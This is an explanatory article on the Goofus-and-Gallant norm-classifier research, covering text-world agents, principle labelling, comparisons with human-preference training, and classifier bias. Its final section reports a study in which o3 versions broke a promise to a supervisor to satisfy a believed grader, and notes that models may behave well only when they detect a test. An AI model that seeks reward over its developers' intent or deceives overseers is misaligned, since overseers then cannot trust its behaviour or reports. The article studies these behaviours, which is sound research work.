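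## What came of the approach in Harrison's later work and in language-model alignment?

Harrison's group had first proposed the classifier as a guide for agents, programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. In 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues, again including Frazier, Riedl and Harrison, tested this use. They built three small text-based worlds in which an agent reads a description of its surroundings and picks from a list of permitted commands.

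### Agents in three text worlds

Each world awards points for a task and also offers chances to behave well or badly.

- In the playground, a child has to collect sports gear and join a team meeting. The child can help or annoy teammates along the way, and neither affects the score.
- In the bank robbery, a superhero has to stop the robbers. The shortest route involves beating an informant and shooting the robbers, while the longer one involves asking questions and talking the robbers into surrendering.
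- In the post office, a clerk has to find and stamp forms. Every time the clerk stops to help someone, one form chosen at random becomes worthless.

An agent trained only to earn points has no incentive to help anyone in the playground, but it does have an incentive to be violent in the robbery and unhelpful in the post office.

The classifier works on sentences, and a command like "eat carrot" is barely a sentence, so the team paid 50 online workers to describe the actions in their own words and kept three descriptions of each action. The classifier had no training on these worlds, so this was zero-shot transfer, which had already given weak results on *Plotto*.

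### Re-ranking the options

The team's two simpler methods multiplied the points for an action by a score from the classifier. This can make the peaceful route through the robbery worth more than the violent one. But it can't teach an agent to help at the post office, because helping earns no points and the product is therefore always zero. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the lost forms, but by their printed formulas, helping earned no normative reward.

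Their other method, policy shaping, leaves the points alone and changes how the agent chooses. The agent's network gives every permitted action a score *a*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Before that step, the program multiplies each score by the gap between the classifier's two outputs for the action, *z*₁ for normative and *z*₂ for non-normative:

new score = *a* × (*z*₁ − *z*₂)

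If stamping a form scores 3 and helping a customer scores 2, an agent with only these two options stamps 73% of the time. If the classifier's gap is 0.5 for stamping and 1 for helping, the scores become 1.5 and 2, and the agent stamps 38% of the time.

This formula also has a flaw, because a network's scores can be negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by a gap of 1.5 gives −3, so a clearly normative action would become less likely. A gap of −1.5 would turn −2 into 3 and make a non-normative action more likely. Adding the gap instead would avoid the problem. As with GPT-2, the code may have differed from the formula.

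### The price of helping

All the agents learned to earn full points in the playground and the robbery. In the robbery, the agent without the classifier came to favour the violent route, while agents trained with the two simpler methods took the peaceful one almost every time. Agents trained with policy shaping favoured the peaceful route less consistently.

At the post office, only policy shaping produced an agent that helped people much, and it earned about 40% of the best task score. The score was low partly because helping always spoils a form in this simulated world, and a developer could raise it by weakening the classifier's influence. But helping didn't cause the whole loss. Al Nahian and colleagues note that the task score fell later in training without any increase in normative actions.

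Their measure of good behaviour is also loose. Outside the robbery, they counted an action as normative if the task didn't require it and it didn't make the task fail. Taken literally, this definition includes annoying a teammate, so the playground results show little about whether the agents behaved well.

The classifier itself was not very reliable in these worlds. The table gives its average confidence in each label for some of the actions, but the two figures for an action don't add up to 1, and the paper doesn't explain why.

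| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On these averages, mocking people rates as normative, and walking south rates worse than beating an informant. Rewording an action could also flip its label, so a user of such a system would have to consider phrasing as well as conduct. When the team tested each set of descriptions separately in the robbery, the agent strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets. With the remaining set, the classifier mislabelled some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones.

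The team also trained its agents with the modified loss from the GPT-2 experiments, but they "generally struggled to converge", meaning they didn't settle on a stable way of acting. The paper gives no figures or cause for this. The unclear direction of the loss may have contributed, but agents that learn from occasional points are also harder to train than a language model that can already write. The failure is a reason not to expect the loss to work elsewhere, but it is only weak evidence about the GPT-2 results.

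### From two labels to named principles

The label "non-normative" doesn't show which norm an action breaks, so the classifier's mistakes are hard to diagnose. *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, a set of slides hosted by the University of Kentucky, calls this issue "Black and White Morality" and then covers extracting principles from the comic.

The group's first attempt was *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2022). Online workers named, in their own words, the social principle that each panel of *Goofus and Gallant* upheld or broke. The researchers sorted the answers for 772 panels into 13 principles, such as politeness, patience and caution. Their better model, which used only text, chose the right principle for 32% of the test panels. People were right 14% of the time, and random guessing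 would be right about 8% of the time.

This doesn't show that the model understood the principles better than people did, because it had trained on 617 labelled panels and its input included whether the character was upholding or breaking the principle. The people got only a description of the scene and the words from the comic. They also judged just 13 panels, one for each principle, so a single odd panel has a large effect on the result. None of the 25 people who judged the cleanliness panel ranked cleanliness first, and it is unlikely that all 25 misunderstood cleanliness.

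A better explanation is that the principles overlap. Waiting your turn, for example, is patient, polite and sensible, but only one of those answers counted as correct. When the researchers merged the 13 principles into 8, people's accuracy rose to 23.5%, while the model's rose only to 35%.

Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) started with a fixed list of 27 principles for the dataset in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They had 150 workers label 400 panels, but the workers agreed only moderately, again because one action can fit several principles. They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label all 819 illustrated panels. They gave it a written description of the scene, the comic's text and whether the character was following or breaking a norm, and had it name the two principles that fitted best. They ran it five times on each panel and kept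 the most frequent answers.

Reviewers checked 100 of these panels. They accepted at least one of the two labels in 93% of cases and both in 61%. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's answers first, and it is easier to agree with a label than to choose it from a list of 27. The 93% therefore shows that the labels were plausible, but people might have chosen different ones themselves.

The same paper returned to the two-label task, on which BERT had scored 94%. A similar BERT classifier scored 73% when trained and tested only on sentences from the illustrated panels. Its smaller training set (655 sentences instead of 832) can't be the main reason, since the original classifier reached 90.8% with about 690. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is a reason to be careful with the 94%. Adding the pictures raised the score from 73% to 77%.

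Neither paper uses the named principles to train an agent or a language model. The principles might make a better reward than two labels do, but so far they are only a way to describe behaviour in more detail.

### Other ways to steer GPT-2

The 2020 experiments on GPT-2 came shortly after two other attempts to control the same model. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four continuations. They used the answers to train a reward model, a network that predicts which text people will prefer. Then they trained GPT-2 to maximise

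*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

where *r* is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that GPT-2 now gives it, and ρ is the probability that it gave it before this training. The second term penalises GPT-2 for drifting away from its earlier writing. Without it, GPT-2 earned high scores by producing gibberish.

The optimal model under this formula multiplies each continuation's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β). The comic-based approach could have used the same formula, with *r* = 1 for a normative sentence and 0 for a non-normative one. If β were 0.5, the odds of a normative sentence would rise by a factor of about 7.4. On ROCStories, where the classifier labelled 64% of GPT-2's sentences non-normative before retraining, that share would ideally fall to about 19%. This calculation is hypothetical, but it shows that the formula pushes the model in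 a definite direction, unlike the penalty Peng and colleagues printed.

Coding mistakes can still undermine a sound formula. In one OpenAI run, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the drift penalty. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so GPT-2 learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

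Ziegler and colleagues also trained one version of GPT-2 on 5,000 human judgements of which text was most positive and happy, and another using a sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the version trained on human judgements in 77% of cases. This is the closest available test of the 2020 decision to use a ready-made classifier. But a classifier trained on product reviews is a poor fit for fiction, so the gap might have been smaller for a norm classifier already trained on the stories in question.

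Training on human choices has its own problems. When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to summaries, GPT-2 mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to stay accurate, and the labellers may have looked for it as a quick check for accuracy.

The other method needs no retraining. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, start from the rule

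p(*x* | *a*) ∝ p(*a* | *x*) × p(*x*)

Here *x* is a text and *a* is a desired quality, such as a positive tone. The rule favours texts that are probable under GPT-2 and that a classifier labels as having the quality. Before choosing each word fragment, the program calculates and makes a few small changes to GPT-2's stored internal values to raise the classifier's probability for *a*, with a correction to keep the text fluent. GPT-2's parameters stay the same throughout, so Peng and colleagues are wrong to describe the method as fine-tuning.

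Their preference for whole sentences is easier to defend. The plug-and-play method has to trace how tiny changes in GPT-2's internal values affect the classifier's output. The comic-trained classifier takes finished text, so it wouldn't fit without changes. Using it as a reward avoids this problem because training needs only the label. However, a user can adjust plug-and-play steering or switch it off at any time, while changing a retrained model means training it again.

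### What became standard

Later alignment work built mainly on human preferences. In their survey *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), Lu, Fang and colleagues describe the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the industry standard. A developer first fine-tunes a language model on answers written by people, then trains a reward model on people's rankings of the language model's answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward those answers receive. The last two steps closely resemble the 2019 procedure of Ziegler and colleagues. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

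Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaces much of the human feedback with judgements from a language model that follows a written list of principles. In both this method and the value-aligned prior, developers set the standard of conduct in advance instead of asking people about each new output. But a written principle is much easier to inspect and change than a standard that a classifier has learned from hundreds of comic-strip sentences.

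These similarities are not evidence of influence. The 2020 paper's documented influence is much narrower. The 2021 agent paper cites it and tries its loss function. *Inferring the Reader* and *XFBoost*, both co-authored by Peng, adapt its technique.

Using a program to score a model's output has become routine, and researchers now often call such a program a grader. It may be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor for a model in use. The grader in the 2020 research gave single sentences one of two labels, while graders in 2026 also score long tasks such as writing working code.

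### When the labels are biased

A model trained against a classifier can pick up the classifier's biases. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, including plug-and-play steering and a filter, and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. With plug-and-play steering, perplexity roughly doubled on tweets in what they call White-Aligned English but rose more than fourfold on tweets that mentioned minority identities. It also rose disproportionately on tweets in African-American English, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

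Human judges found the same pattern in GPT-2's writing. After prompts in African-American English, the detoxified models changed the subject more often and wrote less fluently.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know African-American English tend to mislabel it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of toxicity.

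They didn't test retraining with a reward, but their explanation applies to any method that relies on such labels. That includes the 2020 toxicity experiments, which used a similar collection of online comments. Peng and colleagues report that toxic continuations in those experiments fell from 70% to 50% when the prompt was "black" and from 52% to 32% when it was "asian". Part of that drop could come from GPT-2 learning to avoid the subject, and the researchers report no check for this.

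The risk for the comic-trained classifier is harder to judge. Its original labels came from the characters, so workers' unfamiliarity with a dialect could not have biased them. But the comic probably contains little African-American English, and the classifier might label unfamiliar phrasing badly, as it did in the text worlds. The workers' labels used to adapt it to *Plotto* and science fiction could also have introduced some bias.

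### When a model learns to please its grader

A more recent concern is that a capable model may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, even when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

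The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

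| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on simple questions of coding style, while their responses to other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth varied by task, and the results don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. Models from outside OpenAI are also affected. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8.

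The small GPT-2 of 2020 was very unlikely to be seeking reward. By Højmark and colleagues' definition, a reward-seeking model must represent its grader and act on beliefs about it, and GPT-2 was only continuing stories.

The finding matters more for anyone who repeats the 2020 method with a current model. Such a model might learn to write what a norm classifier accepts without becoming more inclined to follow the norms. In 2020, human judges showed that the classifier overstated the drop in non-normative text for science fiction. Human judges might not catch this newer problem, because the model could also behave well whenever it detected a test.
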